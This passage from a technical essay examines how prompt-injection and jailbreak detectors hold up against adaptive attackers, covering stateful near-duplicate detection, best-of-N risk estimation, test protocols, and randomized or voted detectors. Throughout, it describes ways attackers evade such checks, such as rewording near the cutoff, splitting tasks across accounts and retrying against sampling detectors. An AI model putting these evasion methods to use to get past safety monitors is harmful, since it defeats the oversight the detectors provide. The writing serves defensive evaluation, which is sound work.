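Limits on blocked messages also affect ordinary users. If a detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a lockout after three blocks in a day would affect about 8% of users who send 100 harmless messages that day. An operator could count only blocks with a high score, but this would also give attackers more attempts near the cutoff.

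### Hidden scores and delayed verdicts

Hiding the score takes little effort and forces an attacker to work from verdicts alone. But attacks that need only the final label are well established for image classifiers. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) worked with six common attack methods in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, two that use scores and four that use only labels. These methods don't transfer directly to text, because sentences are harder to adjust in small steps than images. However, Thompson sampling also succeeded in Sun's experiment using verdicts alone.

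An operator can hide the score from users and still use it, for instance to spot the run of scores near the cutoff that an attacker's edits tend to produce. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defence called boundary detection, which flags accounts that send many inputs near the classifier's cutoff. An LLM detector that returns only greedy verdicts could do the same with logged margins. But the method counts these inputs by account, so an attacker can weaken the signal by spreading attempts across many accounts. It also can't detect attacks that the model classifies as safe with high confidence.

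An operator could also hide the verdict. *MalProtect* (2023), a defence for malware classifiers, examines the pattern of incoming queries before passing them on. If it detects an attack, it returns a "malware" label, as though the classifier had produced it. The attacker sees repeated failures and may not realize that a second system is involved. The paper leaves a comparison with other responses to future work, so it is unclear how much the concealment contributes.

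Hiding the verdict from an attacker is harder in a chatbot, because a user can tell a refusal from an answer. It is more practical for email, where the sender of a prompt injection may not see what the assistant does.

There seems to be little research on delaying the verdict. A one-hour delay makes sixty attempts take sixty hours if the attacker needs each result to choose the next wording. The main limit is that an attacker whose wordings don't depend on earlier results can send all sixty at once and wait one hour. A delay would also make a chat service nearly unusable, though an email filter could hold suspicious messages for a while without much harm.

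### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Attackers who refine an input usually send many similar versions of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this similarity to catch them, and reported that its method easily detected the best attacks of the time. "Stateful" means that the defence remembers earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such systems typically work:

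1. Turn each incoming query into a short numerical summary.
2. Compare the summary with those of all the stored queries.
3. If any of them is more similar than a chosen threshold allows, reject the query or ban the account.

The 2019 system kept a separate history for each account. *Blacklight* (2020) criticizes it for catching only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. The Blacklight system compares queries from all users and rejects close matches. Its store of past queries has to be emptied periodically, typically once a day. *Blacklight* calculates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

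These results didn't hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested four stateful defences, including the 2019 system and Blacklight, on image and malware classifiers. Existing attacks had a success rate close to 0% against the best defence, but adaptive versions reached almost 100% against all four. The attacker learned about the similarity rule from the rejections, much as an attacker learns about a detector from its verdicts. Several modified defences the team tried didn't solve the problem.

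Near-duplicate detection probably works less well for text than for images, because an attacker can replace every word of a request but has to keep an altered photograph looking nearly the same. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* warns that similarity checks may also flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. Repetition in newsletters, form letters and quoted email threads would cause the same problem for a text detector, and requiring closer matches to avoid it would let more attacks through.

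A defence can also compare the goals behind requests. *TwinGate* (2026) looks for harmful tasks that an attacker has split across many requests. It doesn't rely on account data, because a monitor that follows one session has to start over when an attacker spreads requests over several identities. *TwinGate* reports much better results than earlier defences, including against adaptive attacks.

Sun and colleagues got worse results when they tested ten policies, including an adapted version of TwinGate. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attacker needed, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

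They also derived a lower bound on an attacker's success against an ideal defender, who knows exactly what each request provides but can't tell which answers the attacker will combine. For their 91 tasks, with one harmless request for each of the 365 pieces, a defender who may block 1% of the harmless requests leaves the attacker at least a 96% chance of success on the least protected task with one attempt. If everyone may try five times, the minimum rises to 99.2%, because harmless users retry too and the defender has to keep blocking them.

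The result depends on harmless and hostile requests looking alike. If harmless requests come from long-standing, recognizable users and the attacker has to use new accounts, a defender can do well by distrusting newcomers, at least until the attacker retries and adapts. The tasks were also artificial programming exercises, and splitting a task is different from rewording a single request. The study therefore shows how hard it is to connect queries from different accounts, but provides little evidence of how often rewording succeeds.

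### Why an average pass rate misleads

All the calculations with a 5% pass rate assume that every harmful request is equally likely to get through. Two detectors could each let through 5% of attempts on average but distribute them differently. The first might allow 5% of the wordings of every harmful request, and the second every wording of one request in twenty and no wording of the others. An attacker with sixty wordings of a particular request would have a 95% chance of success against the first detector but only 5% against the second.

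Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α / (α + β). The chance that all n attempts on a randomly chosen request fail is then

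β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones did. The fractions get closer to 1 because every failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. For large n, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). Doubling the number of attempts removes about 10% of the remaining failures if α is 0.16, and 43% if α is 0.81. (The paper also contains a sentence saying that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, which contradicts its own formula.)

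The model was tested with three automated jailbreak methods on 159 harmful requests, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini as targets and two different judges. Each request was attempted 10,000 times in each of the 12 combinations of method, target and judge. In one combination with Llama as the target, the fitted average success rate was 5.4%. If every request had that success rate, the simple formula would predict success on 95% of requests after 55 attempts each, but the measured number was 484.

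The average can also rank attacks in the wrong order. The table compares two methods against GPT-4.1 mini using the same judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write jailbreaks, and Text Augmentation makes random changes to a prompt. The figures for 15 attempts are calculated from the published parameters.

| Method | Average success rate | 15 attempts, simple formula | 15 attempts, Beta model | 1,000 attempts, measured |
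|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 99% | 52% | 75% |
| Text Augmentation | 15% | 91% | 56% | 93% |

ADV-LLM is nearly twice as successful as Text Augmentation on a single attempt but falls behind it by the fifteenth. ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and almost never on others, while Text Augmentation's success is spread more evenly across requests.

Measuring a separate rate for each request avoids this error but can cause the opposite one. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, so a tester may record its rate as zero. Yet it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. When Feng, Liu and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success after 1,000, predictions based on the recorded rates were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points and were almost always too low. The best version of their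 method was off by 1.7 points.

In the basic model, every request eventually succeeds. The paper therefore includes an extension in which some share of requests never does, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Resending unchanged texts to a perfectly repeatable greedy detector is an extreme case, because every text has a pass rate of either 0 or 1. If 5% of texts pass, the attacker's success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. Once the attacker rewords the texts, requests can have pass rates between 0 and 1, and more attempts help again.

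The model fitted 9 of the 12 combinations well, was borderline on one, and failed the test on two. The experiment used a single set of requests and no frontier models. It measured whether the target model, sampled at temperature 1, gave a harmful answer, so its rates aren't pass rates for a detector. The attempts were also independent, and an attacker who learns from each verdict could succeed sooner.

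The simple average is accurate for an attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt and doesn't care which one succeeds. Against such an attacker, the two detectors in the first example are equally weak. But an attacker who learns which requests the second detector always allows can then get each of them through in one attempt. An operator who tests several wordings of each harmful request should therefore record every request's pass rate and the number of wordings tested.

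## Testing a fixed detector against attackers who adapt

All these calculations start from an assumed pass rate. To measure a real one, an operator needs someone to attack the detector and keep adjusting the attack based on the results.

### How to set up the test

1. Freeze the detector. Fix everything that shapes the verdict, including the threshold, before the attack starts. If the operator repairs the detector halfway through, the test has to start again.
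2. Write down what the attacker knows, what they see after each attempt and how much they may spend.
3. Start from harmful inputs that the detector blocks in their original form.
4. Let the attacker adapt on one set of inputs and runs, and score the result on another.
5. Check that the altered inputs are still harmful.
6. Repeat the whole test at several temperatures, with a new search and the same budget at each.
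7. Send every final text ten times. Report how many requests passed at least once, how many passed every time, and what share of harmless inputs the detector blocks at the same settings.

A success rate is meaningful only for a particular attacker. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, tested models that return only a probability, an option or a score. They gave the attacker 100 queries per item, the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Success also depended on the attacker's tools. On 59 of the items, it rose from 34% to 58% when a stronger language model wrote the attacks.

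The third step prevents a detector's ordinary misses from counting as successful attacks, but the operator should still report those misses. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, studied models that detect security flaws in code. GPT-4o flagged 46% of 5,000 flawed functions, and the attacks then made it miss 87% of those, so under attack it caught only 6% of the 5,000.

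The fourth step guards against luck. Suppose an attacker tests 20 wordings ten times each against a detector that samples, and every wording has a true pass rate of 10%. The luckiest wording will pass about three times out of ten, but new runs would bring its measured pass rate back to about 10%. With a greedy detector, new runs change nothing, but a wording that works on the attacker's practice requests may still fail on others. If the attacker wants one wording for many requests, the scoring set also needs new requests.

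In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how often AI agents' responses showed that they had noticed injected text in a tool's output. They simulated an attacker who knew the target model and used half of the runs to choose among three to six published attack templates, then scored that choice on the other half. GPT-5.4's rate of noticing fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The other models' rates didn't change because each was already at its lowest.

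Agents caused harm in 0.4% of episodes when they noticed the injection and in 63% when they didn't. A single judge labeled both whether they noticed and whether they caused harm, which may have exaggerated the gap. The attacker only selected from existing texts, so one who could write new ones might do better. These agents also weren't separate detectors. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that the same attack could raise or lower the harm done by a complete system, depending on which model takes over when an agent shows no sign of noticing the injection.

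Whoever chooses the detector also has to use separate data for choosing and testing. In its main experiment, *False Floors* picked the safest of up to 44 chat models. A model picked using the test results looked safer than one picked on separate data. Its measured rate of harmful answers was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower when both datasets covered the same categories of request, and 4.5 to 11.3 points lower when the test categories were new. An operator who adjusts a detector's threshold on the test attacks will probably overestimate its performance in a similar way.

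The fifth step is easy to forget. An earlier attack on one of Wang and colleagues' models changed 125 decisions, but in 99 of those cases it had added new facts, so the new decision may well have been right. For a prompt injection, the tester should confirm that the altered text still makes the main model follow the injected instruction, because a text that only gets past the detector isn't a successful attack.

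An invented test with 100 harmful requests illustrates why the last two steps require several temperatures and two success figures. After the attacker finishes, 40 of the final texts have a margin of −2, 30 have a margin of 1 and 30 have a margin of 4.

| Temperature | Average pass rate | Passed at least once in 10 runs | Passed all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 requests | 40 requests |
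| 0.5 | 43% | 62 requests | 33 requests |
| 1 | 44% | 74 requests | 11 requests |

The average hardly changes, but the other columns move a long way in opposite directions.

If false positives weren't counted, a detector that blocks nearly everything would score best. Of the six models that Sun, Oprea and Wong tested, GPT-5-mini was the hardest to evade. The attacks hid 44% of the flaws it had found, compared with at least 87% of those found by each of the other models. But GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of a set of harmless functions, while GPT-4o flagged 36%.

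### What a list of known attacks measures

Running the detector once on a published collection of attacks takes much less effort than testing it against attackers who adapt. It measures how well the detector recognizes existing texts, usually written for another system. The detector's developers may have trained it on the same collection, and nobody revises a text after the detector blocks it. The result is useful for comparing versions of a detector, but an attacker who adapts can usually evade the detector more often than these texts do.

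Wang and colleagues tested a simple defence, an instruction telling the model to disregard outsiders' opinions, against both replayed and adaptive attacks. Of 75 attacks that had succeeded without the instruction, it stopped 41 (55%) when they were replayed. When the attacker could search again with the instruction in place, successes on a set of 59 items fell only from 20 to 14, or 30%. The replay alone would have made the instruction look nearly twice as effective as it was against an attacker who adapts.

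Training on known attacks can mislead in the same way. Sun, Oprea and Wong trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five kinds of attack in their study, then prepared new attacks against the retrained model. Attack success rates fell from 42% to 0.2% for one kind and from 99% to zero for another, but rose from 43% to 90% for a third. An attacker can pick whichever kind works, and the share of detected flaws that at least one attack could hide fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%. The retrained model also found fewer flaws when nobody was attacking it.

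Preparing an attack on the target itself often makes it much more successful. One kind of attack on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded 27% of the time when its text came from a smaller model and 93% when it came from the target. But adapting one kind of attack to another model, CodeAstra, lowered its success rate from 43% to 17%, apparently because the search got stuck. A careful test therefore includes both the known attacks and the adaptive search, and counts the detector as having failed on a request if either gets that request through.

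In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks beat twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero.

### The same attacks at two temperatures

Sun, Oprea and Wong also compared two temperatures. GPT-4o labeled each function as vulnerable or harmless, and an attack succeeded if it changed a function's label from vulnerable to harmless. The overall success rate is the share of functions originally labeled vulnerable for which at least one kind of attack succeeded.

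It was 87.00% at temperature zero and averaged 85.19% over three runs at 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The paper also gives separate results for four kinds of attack. At the higher temperature, two did better, by 0.6 and 2.6 points, and two did worse, by 1.7 and 3.2 points.

Greedy decoding gave this detector no advantage. Sampling did 1.8 points better overall, but that difference is too small to matter much when choosing a setting. This result would be expected if most of the attacks gave the harmful functions a clearly negative margin, because temperature doesn't change a margin's sign.

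The paper concludes that evasion is "structural, not stochastic". That is reasonable for the average evasion rate, but the same functions may not have evaded detection in every run. GPT-4o had flagged about 2,300 functions. If each had independently had an 85% chance of evasion in each run, the overall rate would have varied between runs by about 0.74 points, close to the reported 0.65. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. As in the invented example, a steady average could hide a large difference between the share of functions that evade detection at least once and the share that evade it every time. The paper doesn't report either share for the repeated runs.

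It is less certain how far the result applies to prompt-injection detectors. The basic arithmetic is the same, since both kinds of detector choose between two labels. But the attack texts came unchanged from another model, so the attacker wasn't searching against GPT-4o at either temperature. The experiment therefore shows that a prepared text works about equally well on a greedy and a sampling detector, but not whether random verdicts would slow an attacker who has to learn from them.

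A prompt injection also has to redirect the main model after it passes the detector. This leaves the attacker fewer usable texts, which could put more of the final attempts near the cutoff, where temperature matters most. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and missed more than half of the flaws without any attack. A like-for-like test would take one injection detector, give an attacker the same number of queries at each temperature, and score the resulting texts on new runs. Nobody outside the company could run this test on several of the newest commercial models, because they don't accept a custom temperature.

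### Training against a simulated attacker

Some developers train their detectors against an adaptive attacker. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older method called known-answer detection. The operator tells a language model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being tested. If the model repeats the string, the text is probably clean. If it doesn't, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the detector reports an injection.

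This turns a model's weakness into a sensor, and an easily distracted model makes a more sensitive one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to be more vulnerable to injections than usual. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the detector fixed, a simulated attacker adjusts its injections so that they escape detection and still redirect the main model.
2. With those injections fixed, training updates the detector to catch them and to leave clean texts alone.

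This is a minimax problem, in which training minimizes the maximum number of errors an attacker can cause. Nobody can solve it exactly for a language model, so the procedure approximates a solution over a set number of rounds.

The evaluation covered seven ordinary tasks, nine injected tasks, six language models and nine existing attacks. DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the injections. Known-answer detection with an untrained model had a false-alarm rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of the injections found by an automated search. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks of their own, assuming the attacker knows the weights of both models and the detector's instructions but not the secret string. The detector remained highly effective unless the injected task was the same as the application's own task, for example when the application filters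 spam and the injection only tries to change its answer about one message.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary et al., 2025) later reported attacks that lowered detection rates for this type of detector to as low as 1.5%.

Both results can be correct for the attacks tested. A detector trained this way learns to resist the attacks its simulated attacker can find, but a real attacker may try others. Giving the simulated attacker full access to the weights doesn't remove this limit if its search covers only some kinds of text. The detector's developers also have less reason than an outsider to keep searching once their own attacks fail.

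### A reported success rate of zero

The evidence isn't all on the attackers' side. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe a jailbreak detector for which they report a 0.00% success rate under an adaptive search. It also avoids the randomness of generated answers. The model grades a request from 0 to 9, but instead of sampling a digit, the software reads the scores of all ten digit tokens, turns them into probabilities and calculates the average grade. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, and the detector combines the two averages:

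score = ½ × harmful grade + ½ × (9 − harmless grade)

A request with a harmful grade of 7.2 and a harmless grade of 2.4 scores 6.9. The detector blocks the request if this score is above the operator's threshold. Because the score draws on two questions and ten tokens, a small change in one probability changes it only slightly. An attacker also has to distort the model's answers to both questions, which may be harder than distorting one.

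A reported attack success rate of zero needs the same scrutiny as a high one. Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector, as Liu and colleagues did. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' test can refine a request over a fixed number of rounds, using the main model's earlier responses, so the result applies only to that number of rounds and that search method. Even if a test makes one search for each of 100 harmful requests and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 3%.

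They also count an attack as successful only if the request passes the detector, the main model answers, and a separate judge classifies the answer as harmful. A refusal by the main model therefore lowers the success rate even when the detector has let the request through, and errors by the judge can raise or lower it. To know what the detector contributes, an operator also needs the share of attacks it lets through. The zero success rate is a good reason for an independent team to test SelfGrader with a larger budget, but it can't replace that test.

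### Eight systems under the same attacks

Detectors are hard to compare when each developer tests with different attacks. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li et al., October 2026) tested eight systems on the same texts. Five were LLM judges from the GPT and GLM families, and two were the open-weight guards Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that generates no text and returns a probability for each answer to a fixed question. The study used 50 attack variants, usually with 100 cases per condition, and made 64,478 queries in total.

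Llama Guard 3 and Jev never changed a verdict when they received the same email again. Their robustness was nevertheless very different, as the phishing results show:

| System | Verdicts that changed on a repeat | Phishing caught without an attack | Caught phishing missed under one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 52% | 62% |
| Five LLM judges | 1.5% to 5.2% | 61% to 81% | 0% to 28% |

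Llama Guard 3 was perfectly repeatable, but under this attack it caught only about 20% of the phishing emails and was the weakest system in the comparison. Every LLM judge was less repeatable but more robust. Prompt Guard 2, also a specialized guard model, flagged more injections under the same attack, so specialization can't explain Llama Guard 3's failure.

Jev's results depended on the task. When the task was to recognize harmful requests, the strongest attack got past 9% of Jev's blocks, compared with 56% of GPT-6 Astra's, 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 15% to 28% of the GLM judges'. Li and colleagues note that letting these messages through isn't necessarily a mistake, because an assistant might give a harmless answer to the altered text. They didn't record the answers. Jev also blocked 27% of the harmless requests, while the LLM judges blocked 9% to 17%.

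On phishing, attacks aimed at Jev's structured input reversed its verdict on up to 29% of the emails it had flagged. None of these attacks had worked on harmful requests, and a single robustness score would hide this difference between the tasks. The most successful attack on phishing worked about as well against the two GPT judges (33% and 28%) but less well against the GLM judges (8% to 11%).

The study also included a prompt-injection task with 100 published examples. Jev and the LLM judges caught 95% to 98% of them with no false alarms. Llama Guard 3 caught 30%, which is understandable because its categories cover harmful content, not instructions hidden in a tool's output. Most of the attack variants were for the other tasks, so these high rates mainly apply to known injections.

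The study included a short adaptive search, with at most eight queries for each of the 50 blocked requests nearest to each system's cutoff. The search succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be chance. When the systems returned only verdicts, without probabilities, it succeeded on 4 against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the probabilities didn't protect either system, though successful searches against Jev then needed a median of six queries instead of four.

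Some of those successes may also be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-6 Astra changed its decision on 7.5% of repeated moderation requests. The paper doesn't state the LLM judges' temperature, so we can't tell from its results what greedy decoding would have changed.

### Does a restricted output format help?

Jev is a typed decision model, which means it can answer only in a form the developer has fixed. These models write no text, so they can't pass an attacker's text on to other software. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which explicit injected instructions steered just 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. So a typed model may well resist plain commands.

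Their own November 2026 study tested persuasion instead. The attacker could add clearly labelled comments from outsiders, but the comments couldn't add facts, give orders or claim authority. The 300 test items were yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions about long stories, and film reviews to rate. Jev answered 216 of them correctly at the start of the attack, and the comments changed 75 of those decisions, or 34.7%. An independent check confirmed that 65 of the 75 attacks obeyed the rules.

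The comments changed 66% of Jev's correct answers about the long stories, compared with 22% for the yes-or-no questions and 19% for the reviews. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Jev is weaker when it has to weigh many things together. On items they shared with Jev, five other typed models changed 47% to 67% of their correct decisions. All six models restrict their output, but their robustness varied widely, so the output format can't be what mainly determines it.

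Correctly formatted output is even weaker evidence of robustness when it comes from an ordinary LLM with a prescribed format. In Sun, Oprea and Wong's experiments, more than 99.9% of the answers had the required form, including those that called flawed code harmless. Part of Jev's apparent steadiness also comes from rounding. Li and colleagues found that its severity score changed on 75% of repeated requests, but its final action changed on only 1%, because few scores crossed a threshold.

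Jev's advantage on harmful requests might still come partly from its format, but Jev also differs from the LLM judges in weights and training, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Separating them would require testing the same model, with unchanged weights, in both free-text and restricted formats, using attacks prepared separately for each. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that a restricted format makes verdicts easier to process and may make direct commands less effective, but doesn't stop an attacker from changing the model's judgement.

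The verdicts were also stable, so an attacker could reuse a successful text. Wang and colleagues sent each successful text five more times. 72 of the 75 worked on Jev every time, as did all 225 on the other five models.

Repeatability did help one defence, the Provenance Gate. It asks the model for a decision without outsiders' comments, and accepts a change only if the model reaches the new decision without them. This stopped every replayed attack and required at most one extra query. The proof that outsiders can't influence the result assumes that identical inputs always get identical answers. But the protection comes from leaving out the untrusted text, which a prompt-injection detector can't do because it has to judge that text.

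## Random, voted and secret settings as alternatives

A detector has to read hostile text to judge it, and a fixed detector that misjudges a text once will misjudge it every time. Operators can try to make these errors less predictable to attackers by adding randomness, combining several verdicts or keeping part of the setup secret.

An operator can add randomness by raising the temperature of a single detector, which makes its verdicts noisy, or by keeping several detectors at temperature zero and picking one at random for each input. Someone who resubmits a text can't easily tell which method is in use, because the verdict may change with either. However, the two methods differ a lot against an attacker who prepares.

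### A game with two detectors

An operator has two detectors, A and B, built on different models. An attacker has two wordings of the same harmful request. Wording a gets past only detector A, and wording b gets past only detector B.

| Operator's rule | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A, and the attacker knows it | 100% | 100% |
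| Pick A or B at random each time | 50% | 97% |
| Run both and block if either one blocks | 0% | 0% |

If each of two detectors blocks only one of two wordings, and the system picks a detector at random for each attempt, either wording has a 50% chance of getting through. Over five attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, so random choice helps mainly when the attacker has few attempts. Running both detectors blocks both wordings, but it doubles the work and combines the false alarms of both.

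A wording that passes both detectors defeats all three rules, and such wordings may be common. Sun and colleagues tested models that look for flaws in code, and found that attacks prepared on a different model hid 44% of the flaws that the most resistant model had previously detected. If an attacker had a wording that passes both A and B for 44% of requests, and only wordings that pass one or the other for the rest, a single attempt would succeed 72% of the time against the random choice and 44% of the time against the rule that runs both.

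In the two-detector game, the attacker has to guess which detector will run, because the best wording against A is the wrong one against B. Temperature doesn't force the attacker to guess. Sampling a verdict at T = 1 is the same as comparing P(unsafe) with a randomly drawn threshold, and the attacker's best wording is the one with the lowest margin whatever the threshold is.

### Two theorems about random classifiers

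*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses a more general game. The defender chooses a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. The adversary knows the classifier and can move each input by a small, limited amount to get it misclassified. The adversary also incurs a penalty proportional to either the number of inputs it moves or the distance it moves them.

They prove that this game has no stable pair of fixed strategies, because one side can always do better by changing its choice. For any deterministic classifier, they then construct a random mixture with a lower worst-case score for the attacker:

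1. Find the best attack on the original classifier.
2. Find the classifier that does best against that attack.
3. Use the original more than half of the time and the new classifier for the rest.

In a small example from the paper, an attacker can get 8 points misclassified. Adversarial training, which retrains a classifier on attacked inputs, prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. The mixture halves the success rate of 6 of the original attacks and allows 3 new ones that work half the time, so the expected number of misclassified points is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

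Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained model. Without an attack, its accuracy was slightly lower than the single model's, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

The 0.55 turned out to be too optimistic. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) used an attack designed for random mixtures, and the mixture's accuracy fell below the single model's on five network architectures. This removes the main experimental support for using a mixture, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that a particular training method will find it.

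Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out when a mixture helps. They measure a classifier's risk, which is its error rate after an attacker has changed each input in the worst permitted way. Their formula is

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

For a given input, the matching penny gap is the share of classifiers that the attacker can beat individually, minus the largest share that one altered input can beat at once. In the two-detector game, the attacker can beat each detector individually but only one of them with any single wording, so the gap is 50 points and the mixture's risk is 50%. If one wording passes both, the gap is zero and choosing a detector at random gives no protection.

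The gap is how far a mixture's risk falls below the average risk of its members. A mixture beats its best member only if this gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. If detector A has a risk of 20%, detector B has a risk of 40%, and each is used half the time, the average is 30%, so the mixture beats A only if the gap exceeds 10 points. Random thresholds on a single margin have a gap of zero, because the wording with the lowest margin is the best attack on all of them. Noise from temperature therefore can't beat the best fixed threshold.

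Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier has an equal or lower risk, which seems to contradict Pinot's result. A random detector that blocks an input x with probability h(x) behaves as though it drew a random number between 0 and 1 and blocked whenever h(x) was larger. Each possible number is a threshold that defines a deterministic detector. The random detector's risk is at least the average of theirs, so at least one of them has an equal or lower risk. Knowing the threshold doesn't help an attacker, because the input with the lowest h(x) is the best choice for every threshold.

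For detectors A and B, h(x) is the share that block x, which is 0.5 for both of the attacker's wordings. A threshold below 0.5 blocks x if either detector does, so neither wording passes, while a threshold of 0.5 or more blocks x only if both do, so both wordings pass. Choosing a detector at random falls halfway between these rules, since each wording passes half the time.

Risk combines misses and false alarms in a single number, but many operators have a fixed limit on false alarms. If each detector blocks 4% of harmless inputs and they never block the same ones, the combined rule blocks 8%. An operator with a 4% limit couldn't use the combined rule, but could choose between the detectors at random and still stop half of the single attempts. Raising the thresholds of both detectors might work even better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

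The theorems are consistent because they compare a mixture with different alternatives. Pinot and colleagues compare it with the single classifier they started from, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare it with deterministic rules that can use all its members at once. A mixture can therefore beat each of its members and still do no better than a suitable vote among them. It can use less compute than the vote, since it runs one randomly chosen model per input instead of all of them.

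Pinot's adversary is penalized for changes and doesn't randomize, while Gnecco Heredia's faces no penalty. Both adversaries know everything about the defence except the result of the random draw, and both sets of results measure average success on one draw, not the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. The deterministic result also holds only for two-way verdicts such as block or allow. With three or more classes, as when a detector also has to name the kind of harm, a random classifier can be strictly better than every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that most of the theory has ignored this case.

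### From small image changes to rewording

These papers define the attacker's options by distance. An altered image must stay within a small radius of the original, usually so that people can't see the difference. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, use this limit to give a guarantee for classifiers that add random noise to the image. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a change of size α can shift the probability of any label by at most

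2Φ(α / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α and σ both equal to 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. Their models were more than 82% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of size 0.5.

Nobody can measure a rewording this way, because deleting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. An attacker can also make a text much longer. Guarantees that depend on a radius therefore don't transfer to text, and neither do the measured accuracies. The threshold argument and the matching penny gap apply more generally because they require only a list of the wordings available to the attacker. But nobody knows the full list for a real request, so an operator has to estimate the gap by attacking the detectors.

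Some evidence comes from outside image classification. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and this made it more robust on spam-filtering and intrusion-detection data. However, attackers can allow for randomness. In simulations for *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a randomized defender misled an attacker who trusted every answer, but an attacker who repeated each query and discarded inconsistent answers had a 16.7% higher success rate.

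*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects the random version of its own defence for a similar reason. An attacker who knew about the randomness could succeed reliably with about five times as many queries. Sharad and colleagues tested three random defences for images and found that randomness could help against attackers with little or partial knowledge. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three, though more randomness forced them to search longer or make larger changes. These results suggest that randomness mainly makes attacks harder rather than preventing them.

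### Voting on the same input

An operator can also run a sampling detector several times and combine the verdicts. Assuming independent runs, the table shows how this works for a harmful input that the detector blocks in 60% of runs, another that it blocks in 40%, and a harmless one that it blocks in 5%.

| Rule | Harmful input, 60% per run | Harmful input, 40% per run | Harmless input, 5% per run |
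|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of 5 | 68% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Majority of 25 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Block on any of 5 | 99% | 92% | 23% |

A majority vote approaches the temperature-zero verdict as the number of runs grows. It reduces noise but doesn't correct the detector's errors, so an input that a single run would block 40% of the time gets through more often under a vote. Where greedy decoding is available, it gives the same result in one run. A majority vote makes more sense for models that don't allow temperature zero, or for models that reason before answering, when the final label's probability doesn't reflect most of the variation between runs.

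An attacker can still get past a majority vote of five by retrying. An input with a 60% chance of being blocked on each run passes the vote about 32% of the time, and submitting it five times gives an 85% chance of at least one pass. Storing the outcome of the first vote and reusing it for repeat submissions prevents this.

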